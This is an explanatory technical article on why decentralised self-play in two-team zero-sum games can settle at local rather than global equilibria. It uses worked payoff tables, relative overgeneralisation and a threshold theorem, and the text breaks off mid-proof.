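# Why decentralised self-play can converge to a local rather than a global equilibrium in mixed cooperative-competitive games

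## Two teams, shared rewards and two kinds of equilibrium

In a mixed cooperative-competitive game, each player has both partners and opponents. Football and bridge are examples, as are team video games such as Dota 2, which researchers have used to test artificial intelligence. Programs mostly learn such games by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. When several programs learn in one environment, this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. The usual method for competitive games is self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself. Self-play took programs past human experts at Go and chess, which have one player on each side. Team games add a difficulty, because teammates who learn separately can settle into a way of playing that none of them can improve alone, even though the team would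 earn more if its members changed together.

### Policies, best responses and self-play

A *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each situation an agent may observe. A game with a single simultaneous move has only one situation, so a policy is a way of choosing an action. A *pure strategy* always picks the same action, while a *mixed strategy* picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. A *profile* lists one strategy for every player.

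Write $\pi_k$ for player $k$'s policy, $\pi_{-k}$ for the policies of everybody else, and $U_k$ for player $k$'s expected reward. A *best response* is a policy that earns player $k$ the most while the others stand still:

$$\mathrm{BR}_k(\pi_{-k}) = \arg\max_{\pi_k} U_k(\pi_k, \pi_{-k})$$

A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if every player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third, since an opponent can exploit any bias towards one move.

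*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest form of self-play, in which the agent trains only against its latest version. This works where better policies consistently beat worse ones, but in a game like rock-paper-scissors the agent can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. Fictitious self-play reduces this cycling by drawing opponents evenly from all the agent's past versions.

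Teammates also have to learn, and each commonly learns by itself. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) call this decentralised learning in *Fictitious Cross-Play*: agent $k$ looks for the policy that maximises its own expected return given $\pi_{-k}$, the policies of its teammates and opponents. An agent that learns this way is an *independent learner*, and it treats its teammates as part of the environment. In football, it can evaluate what happens if it alone passes instead of shooting, but not what happens if it passes and a teammate starts running at the same time.

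### The two-team zero-sum game

In a *two-team zero-sum game*, the players fall into two teams, everyone on a team receives the same reward, and the team rewards $U_1$ and $U_2$ satisfy $U_1 + U_2 = 0$ for every combination of actions. Xu and colleagues assume teams of equal size, but the definition doesn't require this.

A two-team game differs from an ordinary two-player contest in the number of separate decision-makers, regardless of how many pieces are on the board. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, point out that if teammates could communicate without limit, the game would reduce to a two-player one. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used one policy to command all the units on its side, so the difficulties of team play never arose, as Xu and colleagues note.

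Two equilibrium notions now come apart. A *local equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium among the individual players. For every team $i$ and every member $n$ of it, no policy $\pi'_{i,n}$ that the member could adopt on its own earns the team more:

$$U_i(\pi_{i,n}, \pi_{i,-n}, \pi_{-i}) \ge U_i(\pi'_{i,n}, \pi_{i,-n}, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{i,-n}$ stands for the policies of the member's teammates and $\pi_{-i}$ for those of the opposing team.

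A *global equilibrium* applies the same test to whole teams. Let a *team best response* be the joint policy that earns a team the most against a given opposing team,

$$\mathrm{BR}_{\text{team}}(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where the maximum runs over everything the members could do together. In a global equilibrium each team plays a team best response to the other.

Every global equilibrium is also a local one. If one member changes policy alone, the team ends up with a joint policy that it could also have chosen together, and in a global equilibrium no such policy gives the team a higher reward. A local equilibrium need not be global, because it rules out gains only from changes by a single player, and joint changes vastly outnumber those. In Google Research Football, a simulated football game that Xu and colleagues use, each of a team's eleven players has 19 actions.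 At any one moment, a team has 198 ways for a single player to switch action and about 116 trillion ways for some or all of them to switch.

Nash's theorem guarantees that a local equilibrium exists. A global equilibrium also exists if each team can use any joint probability distribution over its members' actions, because each team then acts as a single player whose moves are the team's joint actions. To produce such a distribution, teammates may need to share a random draw before play, which is known as ex ante correlation.

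The distance from a global equilibrium has a standard measure, *team exploitability*:

$$e_{\text{team}}(\pi) = U_2(\pi_1, \mathrm{BR}_{\text{team}}(\pi_1)) + U_1(\mathrm{BR}_{\text{team}}(\pi_2), \pi_2)$$

Each term is the reward a team would earn by playing its best joint response to the opposing team's policy. Since $U_1(\pi) + U_2(\pi) = 0$, the sum of the two terms equals the gain team 1 could make by a joint change plus the gain team 2 could make. Neither gain can be negative, so team exploitability is zero exactly when neither team has a profitable joint change, that is, at a global equilibrium. A version that counted only single-player changes would be zero at every local equilibrium, so it could not distinguish local equilibria from global ones.

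### A game with two players on each side

The smallest interesting case has two players per team and two actions, 0 and 1. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. When a team's first player chooses 1, the team loses 2 points to the other team. When its second player chooses 1, it loses 1 point to the other team. Team 1 also starts with a bonus of 1. The exception to these rules is that team 1 earns 2 if both its players choose 1 while both players of team 2 choose 0.

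If the rule applies to pure actions, and players who randomise earn the average, team 1's rewards are as follows. Team 2's rewards are the negatives of these.

| Team 1 plays | Team 2 plays (0,0) | Team 2 plays (0,1) | Team 2 plays (1,0) | Team 2 plays (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose every player chooses 0, so that team 1 earns 1. Team 1's reward drops to −1 if its first player alone switches to 1, and to 0 if its second player does. If one member of team 2 switches instead, team 1's reward rises to 2 or 3. No player gains by switching alone, so this profile is a local equilibrium.

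This equilibrium is not global, because the two players of team 1 can get a reward of 2 by switching together to (1,1) while the other team's strategy stays fixed. Independent learners evaluate only the two solo switches, and both make the team worse off.

The reward of 2 is not the value of the better equilibrium, though, because team 2 will respond. Against (1,1), team 2 does best with (0,1), which leaves team 1 with −1. Team 2 needs no coordination to make this switch, since only its second player has to change. Team 1 then does better by returning to (0,0), after which team 2 does better by returning to (0,0) as well, and the cycle repeats. No pair of pure joint actions is stable, so a global equilibrium has to involve mixing.

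Finding it is a matter of crossing out. For team 1, (0,0) beats both (0,1) and (1,0) in every column of the table, so neither of those can belong to an equilibrium. Against the two rows that remain, team 2 always prefers (0,1) to (1,0) and to (1,1). What is left is a game with two choices a side:

| Team 1 plays | Team 2 plays (0,0) | Team 2 plays (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 2 | −1 |

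Let team 1 play (0,0) with probability $p$ and (1,1) otherwise. It earns $2 - p$ if team 2 plays (0,0) and $3p - 1$ if team 2 plays (0,1). Both equal 1.25 at $p = 3/4$. The small table is symmetric, so by the same calculation team 2 plays (0,0) with probability 3/4 and (0,1) with probability 1/4. In the full table, neither team gains by switching to a crossed-out action. Against team 2's mixture, team 1 would earn only 0.25 with (0,1) and −0.75 with (1,0). Against team 1's mixture, team 2 would lose 2.25 with (1,0) and 3.25 with (1,1).

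The joint switch gains team 1 a point while team 2 keeps choosing 0, and the global equilibrium is worth a quarter of a point more to team 1 than the local one. Team exploitability distinguishes the two equilibria. When everyone chooses 0, team 1's best joint reply earns 2 and team 2's earns −1, so exploitability, their sum, is 1. Right after team 1 switches to (1,1), the best replies earn 2 and 1, and exploitability rises to 3. Team 1 then has a higher reward but a worse policy. At the global equilibrium, the best replies earn 1.25 and −1.25, and exploitability is 0.

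Team 2 can play its mixture without coordinating, because only its second player randomises. Team 1 must mix between (0,0) and (1,1) without ever playing (0,1) or (1,0), which its players cannot do by randomising independently.

### Why self-play scores do not reveal the failure

In a symmetric game, a team's average score against its own copy cannot show whether training has stopped short of the better equilibrium. A two-team game is symmetric if exchanging the sides exchanges the rewards, so that $U(x,y) = -U(y,x)$ for any joint policies $x$ and $y$, where $U$ is the reward of the team whose policy comes first. If both teams use the same policy, $U(x,x) = -U(x,x)$, so $U(x,x) = 0$. A team therefore averages zero against its own copy whether its players are novices, stuck at a local equilibrium or at the global equilibrium.

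The example above is not symmetric, because team 1 has an advantage, but tossing a coin to decide who plays as team 1 makes it symmetric. A team then earns 1 as team 1 and −1 as team 2 at the local equilibrium, and 1.25 and −1.25 at the global equilibrium, so it averages zero at both. The equilibria differ in how a team does against a challenger that coordinates. Against a team that always chooses 0, such a challenger earns 2 as team 1 and −1 as team 2, an average of 0.5.

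Games against older copies give a little more information, because a rising score shows that the policy has improved on its earlier versions. But if all the older copies avoid the same joint move, these games will not show whether the current policy can defend against it. The reliable check is to freeze the policy and jointly train an opposing team to beat it. This estimates team exploitability but requires a separate training run.

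### "Local" and "global" in other papers

Xu and colleagues use "local" and "global" in the senses defined above, but in work on optimisation "local" usually refers to distance. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local Nash equilibrium as a point from which neither of two players gains by moving less than some small distance $\delta$, though a player might still gain by moving further. In a team game, "local" instead limits who may deviate, so at a local equilibrium no player gains by changing strategy alone, however large the change. In the 2-against-2 game, for example, a member of team 1 loses by going from never choosing 1 to always choosing it.

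"Global" is more likely to mislead, because some authors use it for the weaker notion. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members all play the same strategy. It proves that if no small change to the common strategy raises the team's reward, then no single player can gain by any change, and it extends the result to games among several teams. The equilibrium is "global" in that it rules out gains from changes of any size by one player. Xu and colleagues would call it a local equilibrium, and the theorem does not guarantee that symmetric teams reach the team optimum. Emmons and colleagues identify broad classes of games in which members can still raise the team's reward by changing strategies together and no longer all playing the same one.

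A third use appears in the abstract of *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024), which contrasts a "global ex ante equilibrium" with a sub-optimal one at which training stops because the method can represent only some of a team's joint policies. This limit applies even when the team trains as a unit.

The global equilibrium goes by several names. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (2024) uses "team-Nash equilibrium" for play in which the members of each team coordinate on a best team response. Liu and colleagues use "correlated-team maxmin equilibrium" and call it unexploitable because even a perfectly coordinated opposing team gains nothing by deviating.

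### What carries over from two-player games

With one player on each side, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same, since a team of one has no joint changes to make. Much of the confidence in self-play comes from that setting. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game has a single value, the same at all its Nash equilibria, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. In self-play, if both players use a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose long-run average reward is no worse than that of the best fixed action in hindsight, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the theory of self-play does not extend beyond two players.

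The 2-against-2 game shows that a no-regret guarantee for each player is weaker than one for each team. If all four players always choose 0, none of them has any regret, because each would have earned less by always choosing 1. But Team 1 as a unit earns one point per round less than it would with its best fixed joint action, and no player's individual regret includes that loss.

Local equilibria can also have different values. The same game has another one, in which the players of team 1 choose 1 with probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.71, the first player of team 2 always chooses 0, and the second chooses 1 with probability 0.29. No player gains by deviating alone, and team 1 earns only about 0.59. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues likewise report that when a team faces a single adversary, the worst Nash equilibrium can be far from the best. When teammates must randomise separately,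 the game may not even have a single value. As *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) recounts, Schulman and Vazirani proved that the most a team can guarantee itself may then be less than the lowest payoff its opponents can hold it to.

The underlying cause is the shape of the team's reward. A lone player's expected reward is linear in its own probabilities, so if switching fully to another strategy raises that reward, shifting slightly towards it does too, and small steps find the improvement. A team's reward contains products of its members' probabilities, and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, identify the resulting loss of convexity as the key obstacle. They prove that computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium, a local one, is PPAD-complete with two players on each team. This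 is as hard as in games with no zero-sum structure, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

In the 2-against-2 game the products are easy to see. Let both members of team 1 choose 1 with the same probability $q$ while team 2 stays at (0,0). The team earns

$$1 - 3q + 4q^2.$$

The reward is 1 at $q = 0$, falls to about 0.44 at $q = 3/8$, returns to 1 at $q = 3/4$, and reaches 2 at $q = 1$. If two players shift gradually and in step towards the better joint action, their reward therefore drops at first and exceeds its starting value only once they are more than three quarters of the way there.

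## Why a learner avoids an action that needs its partners

The dip in the 2-against-2 game explains why a team stays at a local equilibrium, but not why it ends up there. Teammates that start by choosing all their actions equally often can also drift away from the best joint action. Each judges an action by the rewards it earns with partners that have not yet learned their own part, and an action that needs its partners earns low rewards at that stage. This leads to what researchers call *relative overgeneralisation*, where a learner comes to prefer an action that earns tolerable rewards with many partner actions over one that earns the highest reward with the right partner action.

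The effect doesn't depend on the opposing team, so suppose that team's policy is fixed. The learning team's members then play a purely cooperative game.

### One update at a time

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a game in which two teammates choose A, B or C at the same time. The team earns 3 if both choose A, loses 6 if only one does, and otherwise earns nothing.

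| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| **B** | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the teammates use independent Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. Each keeps an estimated value $Q$ for each of its own actions. After a round in which it chose action $a$ and the team received reward $r$, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward:

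$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. The learner does not record what its partner did, so its estimate for A blends the rounds in which the partner also chose A with the rounds in which it did not. If the partner chooses A with probability $p$, the estimates settle near

$$Q(A) = 3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6, \qquad Q(B) = Q(C) = -6p.$$

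A has the higher value only if $p > 2/5$. When both teammates start by choosing uniformly at random, $p$ is 1/3, so A is worth −3 and the other two actions are worth −2.

Each learner therefore shifts some probability from A to B and C. Its partner then succeeds less often when playing A, and so estimates a lower value for A. B's value exceeds A's by $6 - 15p$, which is 1 at the start and grows as $p$ falls. Suppose both learners repeatedly multiply the probability of each action by $e^{0.1Q}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.31 after one update, to 0.25 after three and to 0.02 after ten.

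Neither learner makes an estimation error. Each almost never plays A, which makes A a bad action for the other. If both had started by playing A with probability 0.45, the same rule would have led them to the joint action with a payoff of 3.

### How willing the partners must be

The threshold of 2/5 is a case of a general formula. Let the team earn $R$ when both choose A, lose $L$ when only one does, and earn $S$ when neither does, with $R$ greater than $S$. Then A is worth $pR - (1-p)L$ and the safe action is worth $(1-p)S - pL$, so A is better when

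$$p > \frac{S+L}{R+S+2L}.$$

A larger loss raises this threshold, but never to one half. Two teammates who had only these two actions and started at random would therefore always find the better one. Zhu and colleagues' game has this form, except that the safe option is split into two actions, B and C. If these were merged, a random start would have $p = 1/2$, where A is worth −1.5 and the safe action −3, so the learners would cooperate. Whether undecided teammates learn to cooperate thus depends partly on how often they initially choose the cooperative action. In Google Research Football, a uniformly random player picks each of its 19 actions about 5% of the time.

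The threshold is higher if some action pays $S$ *whatever* the partner does. A must then beat a constant, which requires

$$p > \frac{S+L}{R+L},$$

and this can come close to 1.

Larger teams raise both thresholds. Suppose that $N$ teammates earn $R$ only if all of them choose A, earn $S$ if none does, and lose $L$ otherwise. Each of a player's $N-1$ partners independently chooses A with probability $p$, so all of them do so with probability $p^{N-1}$ and none does with probability $(1-p)^{N-1}$. The value of A is then $p^{N-1}(R+L) - L$, and that of the safe action is $(1-p)^{N-1}(S+L) - L$. A is better when

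$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \left(\frac{S+L}{R+L}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

If there is also an action that always yields $S$, $p$ rather than the odds $p/(1-p)$ must exceed the right-hand side. The thresholds for the rewards in Zhu and colleagues' game are as follows.

| Team size | Safe action also loses 6 if a partner tries A | Some action always pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
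| 6 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The middle column rises slowly, but successes become rare much faster. If everyone chooses among three actions at random, a player that tries A finds all its partners doing the same in one round out of three in a team of two, one out of 243 in a team of six, and one out of 59,049 in a team of eleven. One partner that rarely plays A can also discourage the others from playing it. When partners differ, the product of their odds must exceed $(S+L)/(R+L)$, which is 2/3 in the example. If one partner plays A 10% of the time and all the others 50%, the product is only 1/9.

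A learner can avoid a cooperative action even when miscoordination brings no loss. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini et al., 2019) uses a game in which each of $n$ players has one cooperative action and two others. The team earns $n$ if everyone cooperates, nothing if only some do, and $n/2$ if nobody does. If two players start by choosing at random, all three actions have the same average value. With six players, the cooperative action is worth about 0.02 on average and each of the others about 0.40.

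By the same calculation, the coordination problem in the 2-against-2 game is fairly mild. If team 2 always chooses 0, team 1's first player gains from choosing 1 when its partner does so more than half the time, and the second player gains when its partner does so more than a quarter of the time. A team that started with random choices would probably reach (1,1) if its opponents were not learning too.

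### The stag hunt and its limits as a comparison

Game theorists study a similar conflict in the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant* because both hunters get more there. In a symmetric game with two actions, they called an equilibrium *risk-dominant* if its action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action half the time. Hunting hare is risk-dominant when the stag is not worth enough to make up for an even chance of catching nothing.

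Relative overgeneralisation resembles convergence to a risk-dominant equilibrium, but teammates share their rewards and players in a stag hunt do not. The A-and-B game becomes a stag hunt if a player who chooses A alone loses 6 while its partner gets 0. B then gives 0 whatever the partner does, and the probability of the partner choosing A above which A is the better choice rises from 2/5 to 2/3, which makes B risk-dominant. When the team shares the loss, B is also risky, because the team loses 6 if the partner chooses A. In a symmetric two-player, two-action game with a shared reward, the better of two equilibria is therefore always risk-dominant as well. A team whose players start out equally likely to choose each action fails only if there is a further obstacle, such as a low starting probability for the cooperative action, or another action that is safe whatever the partner does.

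### Where the idea came from

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the *climbing game*, which contains such a safe action. Both players receive the number in the table.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
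| **Player 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculate in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that player 1's actions a, b and c are worth −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 against a partner that chooses at random. Both players therefore begin by favouring c, which never gives a negative reward. They then improve one at a time, as player 1 finds that b gives 6 against c and player 2 finds that b gives 7 against b. They stop improving at (b,b), because a player that switches to a alone brings the team −30. Even before the pair reaches (b,b), if player 2 mixes only a and b, player 1 does better with a than with c only when player 2 chooses a more than 73% of the time.

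Claus and Boutilier also devised the *penalty game*, in which two players each earn 10 if both choose a or both choose c, and 2 if both choose b. If one chooses a and the other c, both receive a penalty, and for every other combination they earn nothing. Against a random partner, a and c earn less on average than b once the penalty exceeds 8. In their experiments, larger penalties made the players less likely to end up at one of the two best equilibria.

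The term "relative overgeneralisation" came from evolutionary computation, where programs improve candidate solutions by selection and random variation. In cooperative coevolution, separate populations each evolve one part of a solution, and the algorithm scores an individual by combining it with members of the other populations. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, argued that these populations tend to gather on a broad but suboptimal peak and miss a narrow, higher one, because individuals on the broad peak score reasonably well with more of the available partners. A later paper, *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, credits Wiegand with the term and describes the winning individuals as "jacks-of-all-trades". Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, modelled both cooperative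 coevolution and multi-agent Q-learning with replicator dynamics, equations in which actions with above-average rewards gain probability.

Wiegand's dissertation also shows that learners can get stuck without any averaging. In one test problem, a string of bits scores lower the more 1s it contains, except that the string of all 1s scores highest. Wiegand divided the string into at least four parts and kept a single candidate for each. The algorithm accepted a change to one part only if the whole string's score did not fall. It almost always failed on long strings, whether the parts took turns or changed simultaneously, because filling one part with 1s lowers the score unless every other part is already all 1s. The averaging in relative overgeneralisation is a separate obstacle that can push learners away from the best joint action before they have settled anywhere.

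### Continuous actions

Some actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, and a learner cannot keep a separate estimate for every possible value. Many methods instead use *policy gradients*, which adjust the policy in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) shows that relative overgeneralisation affects these methods too. Each agent's gradient weights its actions by their average reward over the other agents' current policies, the same average that independent Q-learning uses.

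In their test game, two agents each pick a number, and the team's reward surface has two hills. The low one peaks at 0 when both agents choose −5, and the high one at 10 when both choose 5, but the low hill is about three times as wide. Over most of the surface, the gradient leads to the low hill. At (0,0) the reward is about −4.4. If both agents moved together towards 5, the reward would fall to about −8.6 before it began to rise. If one agent went to 5 alone, the reward would fall to −11.1.

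Wei and colleagues ran MADDPG, a policy-gradient method that trains each agent with a value function covering everyone's actions, and it did not reach the high hill in any of 50 runs. Besides averaging over partners, another obstacle was that the gradient depends only on the nearby slope. A single program that controlled both numbers and followed the gradient from (0,0) would also climb the low hill.

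### Exploration and learning rates

In Zhu and colleagues' game, more exploration alone cannot make A look better to a learner, although its partner will sometimes try A at the same time. Suppose both learners favour B, but with probability $\varepsilon$ choose one of the three actions at random. Each then plays A with probability $\varepsilon/3$. A would look better to the other only if $\varepsilon/3$ exceeded 2/5, but it is at most 1/3, even if they explore all the time. At a more usual exploration rate of 10%, a learner that tries A finds its partner playing another action 29 times out of 30.

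Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) reach a related result in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* for methods that build the team's value from the agents' individual values. They changed the training targets so that the exact rewards of inferior joint actions no longer mattered. Exploration could then move the team away from a worse joint action, but the exploration rate needed approached 100% as the number of agents or actions grew.

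Gradually reducing exploration sometimes leads learners to a good equilibrium, depending on the game and the schedule. Matignon and colleagues tested independent Q-learners on the penalty game with a penalty of 100, in trials of 3,000 rounds. A *temperature* set how randomly the learners chose actions. It began at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed fraction each round. When it shrank by 10% a round, none of the 1,000 trials ended at a good equilibrium. The success rate was 61.7% at 1% a round and 96.6% at 0.3%. At 0.2% it fell to 73.4%, probably because the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended.

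In the climbing game, the same method found the best joint action in only 16% of trials, even with the best schedule Matignon and colleagues could find. A likely reason is that both players in this game move towards b, and playing a is dangerous when the partner plays b. In the penalty game, a is dangerous only while the partner still plays c, so a pair that slowly gives up c can settle safely on a.

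Larger teams make exploration noisier, because each agent is affected by the random choices of all its partners. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to up to five agents and made the reward for the mediocre joint action random. Independent Q-learners found the best outcome in every trial with two agents and in 98% of trials with three, but in only 6% with four and 10% with five, even though larger teams had more rounds to learn.

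Lowering the learning rate helps even less. The rate controls how fast the estimates and policies move, but which action looks better depends only on $p$. If the step size in the example were cut to a tenth, A would collapse along nearly the same path, over about ten times as many updates. Matignon and colleagues also tested a method that takes small steps when it is doing better than its average policy would and larger steps when it is doing worse. It never found the best joint action in the climbing game or in the penalty game with a penalty of 100.

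### A value function that covers the whole team

A *central value function* estimates the value of the team's situation, or of its joint actions, from information about all the agents. Many methods use one only during training, so that each agent can still act alone. A learner that knows the value of every joint action can tell A with a cooperating partner from A without one, which seems to remove the cause of the problem, but an earlier test of a version of this idea found little benefit. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners observed their partner's choices and learned a value for every combination of actions, yet performed only slightly better than independent learners in a simple coordination game.

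A joint-action learner compares its own actions by averaging their joint values, weighted by how often its partner has chosen each action. In Zhu and colleagues' game with a random partner, this again gives −3 for A and −2 for B. The learner has learned that (A,A) yields a reward of 3, but it averages that value with the others.

The same thing happens in MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method with a central value function that estimates the reward the team can expect in its current situation. Each agent makes an action more likely if its *advantage*, the result minus that estimate, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In Zhu and colleagues' game, when both players choose at random, the expected reward is −2.33. A then has an advantage of −0.67 and B an advantage of +0.33, even if the central function is perfectly accurate. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao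 and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the reason such methods give up good actions, since an action can have a negative advantage simply because the teammates are still playing badly.

MADDPG has a value function for joint actions, but it pairs each agent's action with partner actions drawn from a store of past experience, and so in effect averages over what the partners used to do. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Negotiated Reasoning* that agents can avoid relative overgeneralisation if, during training, each models the others as following their part of the optimal joint policy, and if, during play, each agent's model of the others matches what they actually do. A central value function can provide the information for this, but only if training is guided by the best joint action instead of the average over current partners.

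That joint action is also harder to find in larger teams. In the six-player version of their game, Castellini and colleagues trained a single network to estimate the value of each of the 729 joint actions separately. After 100,000 randomly chosen examples, about 137 for each joint action, it had still not learned the correct values. Networks for individual agents learned to rank the mediocre joint actions correctly but not the best one. Of the designs they tested, only the one that added up a value for every pair of agents ranked the best joint action correctly.

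## A game in which self-play misses the better equilibrium

When a team's opponents keep their strategies fixed, the team faces a purely cooperative problem. In self-play the opponents are copies of the learners, so they change whenever the learners do. Xu and colleagues built a game, simple enough to solve by hand, that shows the effect of these changing opponents. Its global equilibrium is a pure strategy, unlike that of the 2-against-2 game, so a team that misses it is not failing because its members cannot coordinate their random choices.

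### The payoffs

Two teams of $N$ identical players meet, and each player chooses 0 or 1. Only the number of 1s on each side matters. If one team has $a$ of them and the other has $b$, the first team earns

$$U(a,b) = \begin{cases} a-b & \text{if } a \ge 1 \text{ and } b \ge 1 \\ \epsilon b & \text{if } a = 0 \text{ and } b < N \\ C & \text{if } a = 0 \text{ and } b = N \end{cases}$$

and the rule $U(a,b) = -U(b,a)$ supplies the remaining cases. The constants satisfy $0 < \epsilon \ll C \ll N$. As long as both teams have at least one 1, every further 1 is worth a point to its team. A team with no 1s at all plays by different rules: it wins a little against most opponents and wins $C$ against a team that plays nothing but 1s.

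With $N=3$, $C=1.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the values that Xu and colleagues use in their own experiment with the game, a team earns:

| 1s in own team | Opponents have 0 | Opponents have 1 | Opponents have 2 | Opponents have 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **1** | −0.1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **2** | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **3** | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

"All-0" means that every member of a team chooses 0, and "all-1" that every member chooses 1. All-0 never loses, because no entry in the top row is negative. The game is symmetric, so neither team can guarantee itself more than 0, and two teams playing all-0 are therefore at a global equilibrium. This is the only global equilibrium, because any other strategy, pure or mixed, sometimes includes a 1 and so loses on average to all-0.

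If both teams play all-1, each earns 0. If one player switches to 0 alone, its team's payoff falls by 1, and if two switch together, it falls by 2. The team gains only if all three switch, which earns it 1.5. All-1 is therefore a local equilibrium but not a global one, with a team exploitability of $2C$, or 3 in this example. In larger teams, a joint change is still profitable only if every member takes part.

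### What one player gains by choosing 0

An independent learner compares its own two actions and nothing else. Let $Q_i(0)$ and $Q_i(1)$ be the average rewards that player $i$'s team earns when $i$ chooses 0 or 1, given how everyone else currently plays, and let $D_i = Q_i(0) - Q_i(1)$. The learner moves towards 0 when $D_i$ is positive and towards 1 when it is negative. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the payoff table gives the difference for each combination of other players' choices:

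| Teammates choosing 1 | No opponent chooses 1 | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| **1** | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **2** | 1.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Choosing 0 is better if all of the player's teammates choose 0, or if all of its opponents do. In every other case, the player gets exactly one point less by choosing 0.

For teams of any size, the difference starts at −1. It rises by $1+\epsilon$ if no opponent chooses 1, and by $1+\epsilon$ for each opposing 1 if no teammate chooses 1. It rises by a further $C - N\epsilon$ in two extreme cases, when the teammates are all at 0 and the opponents all at 1, or the other way round. Averaging over everyone's random choices then gives Xu and colleagues' formula. Write $z$ for the probability that all of $i$'s teammates choose 0 and $w$ for the probability that they all choose 1. Let $Z$ and $W$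 be the same probabilities for the whole opposing team, and $M$ the expected number of 1s among the opponents. Then

$$D_i = (1+\epsilon)Z + (1+\epsilon)zM + (C-N\epsilon)(zW + wZ) - 1.$$

Every positive term contains $z$ or $Z$. Unless nearly everyone already favours 0, both are tiny when teams are large, and the −1 outweighs the positive terms.

### Learners that follow past values

Xu and colleagues prove their result for the class of learning rules with a property they call *preference preservation*, which has two parts. First, if action $x$ has been worth at least as much as action $y$ at every update so far, the learner does not lower the probability of $x$ relative to that of $y$. Second, if only two actions are in play, a larger past advantage in value for one of them, or a higher current probability of choosing it, never makes the learner less likely to choose it next.

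According to Xu and colleagues, preference preservation holds for fictitious self-play, replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights, follow the regularised leader and counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used for poker. It also holds for versions of these methods that turn values into probabilities with a softmax. Several of these methods provably find a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, at least on average over time. Preference preservation is a weak requirement, and a sensible one for a learner on its own, since it amounts to not abandoning an action that has always looked better.

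### Why self-play fails below a threshold

Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues concerns the starting policies. It states that a preference-preserving learner in self-play cannot converge to all-0 if, for every player, the starting probability that all its teammates choose 0 satisfies

$$z \le \frac{1}{N+1+2C+\epsilon}.$$

The proof replaces each positive term of $D_i$ with something larger and shows that the total still cannot outweigh the −1. In self-play the opposing team is a copy of the learner's own team. A whole team chooses 0 no more often than a given player's teammates do, so $Z \le z$. The opponents have at most $N$ 1s, so $M \le N$. Since $W$ and $w$ are probabilities, $zW + wZ$ is at most $2z$. Hence, with $\epsilon$ small enough that $N\epsilon \le C$,

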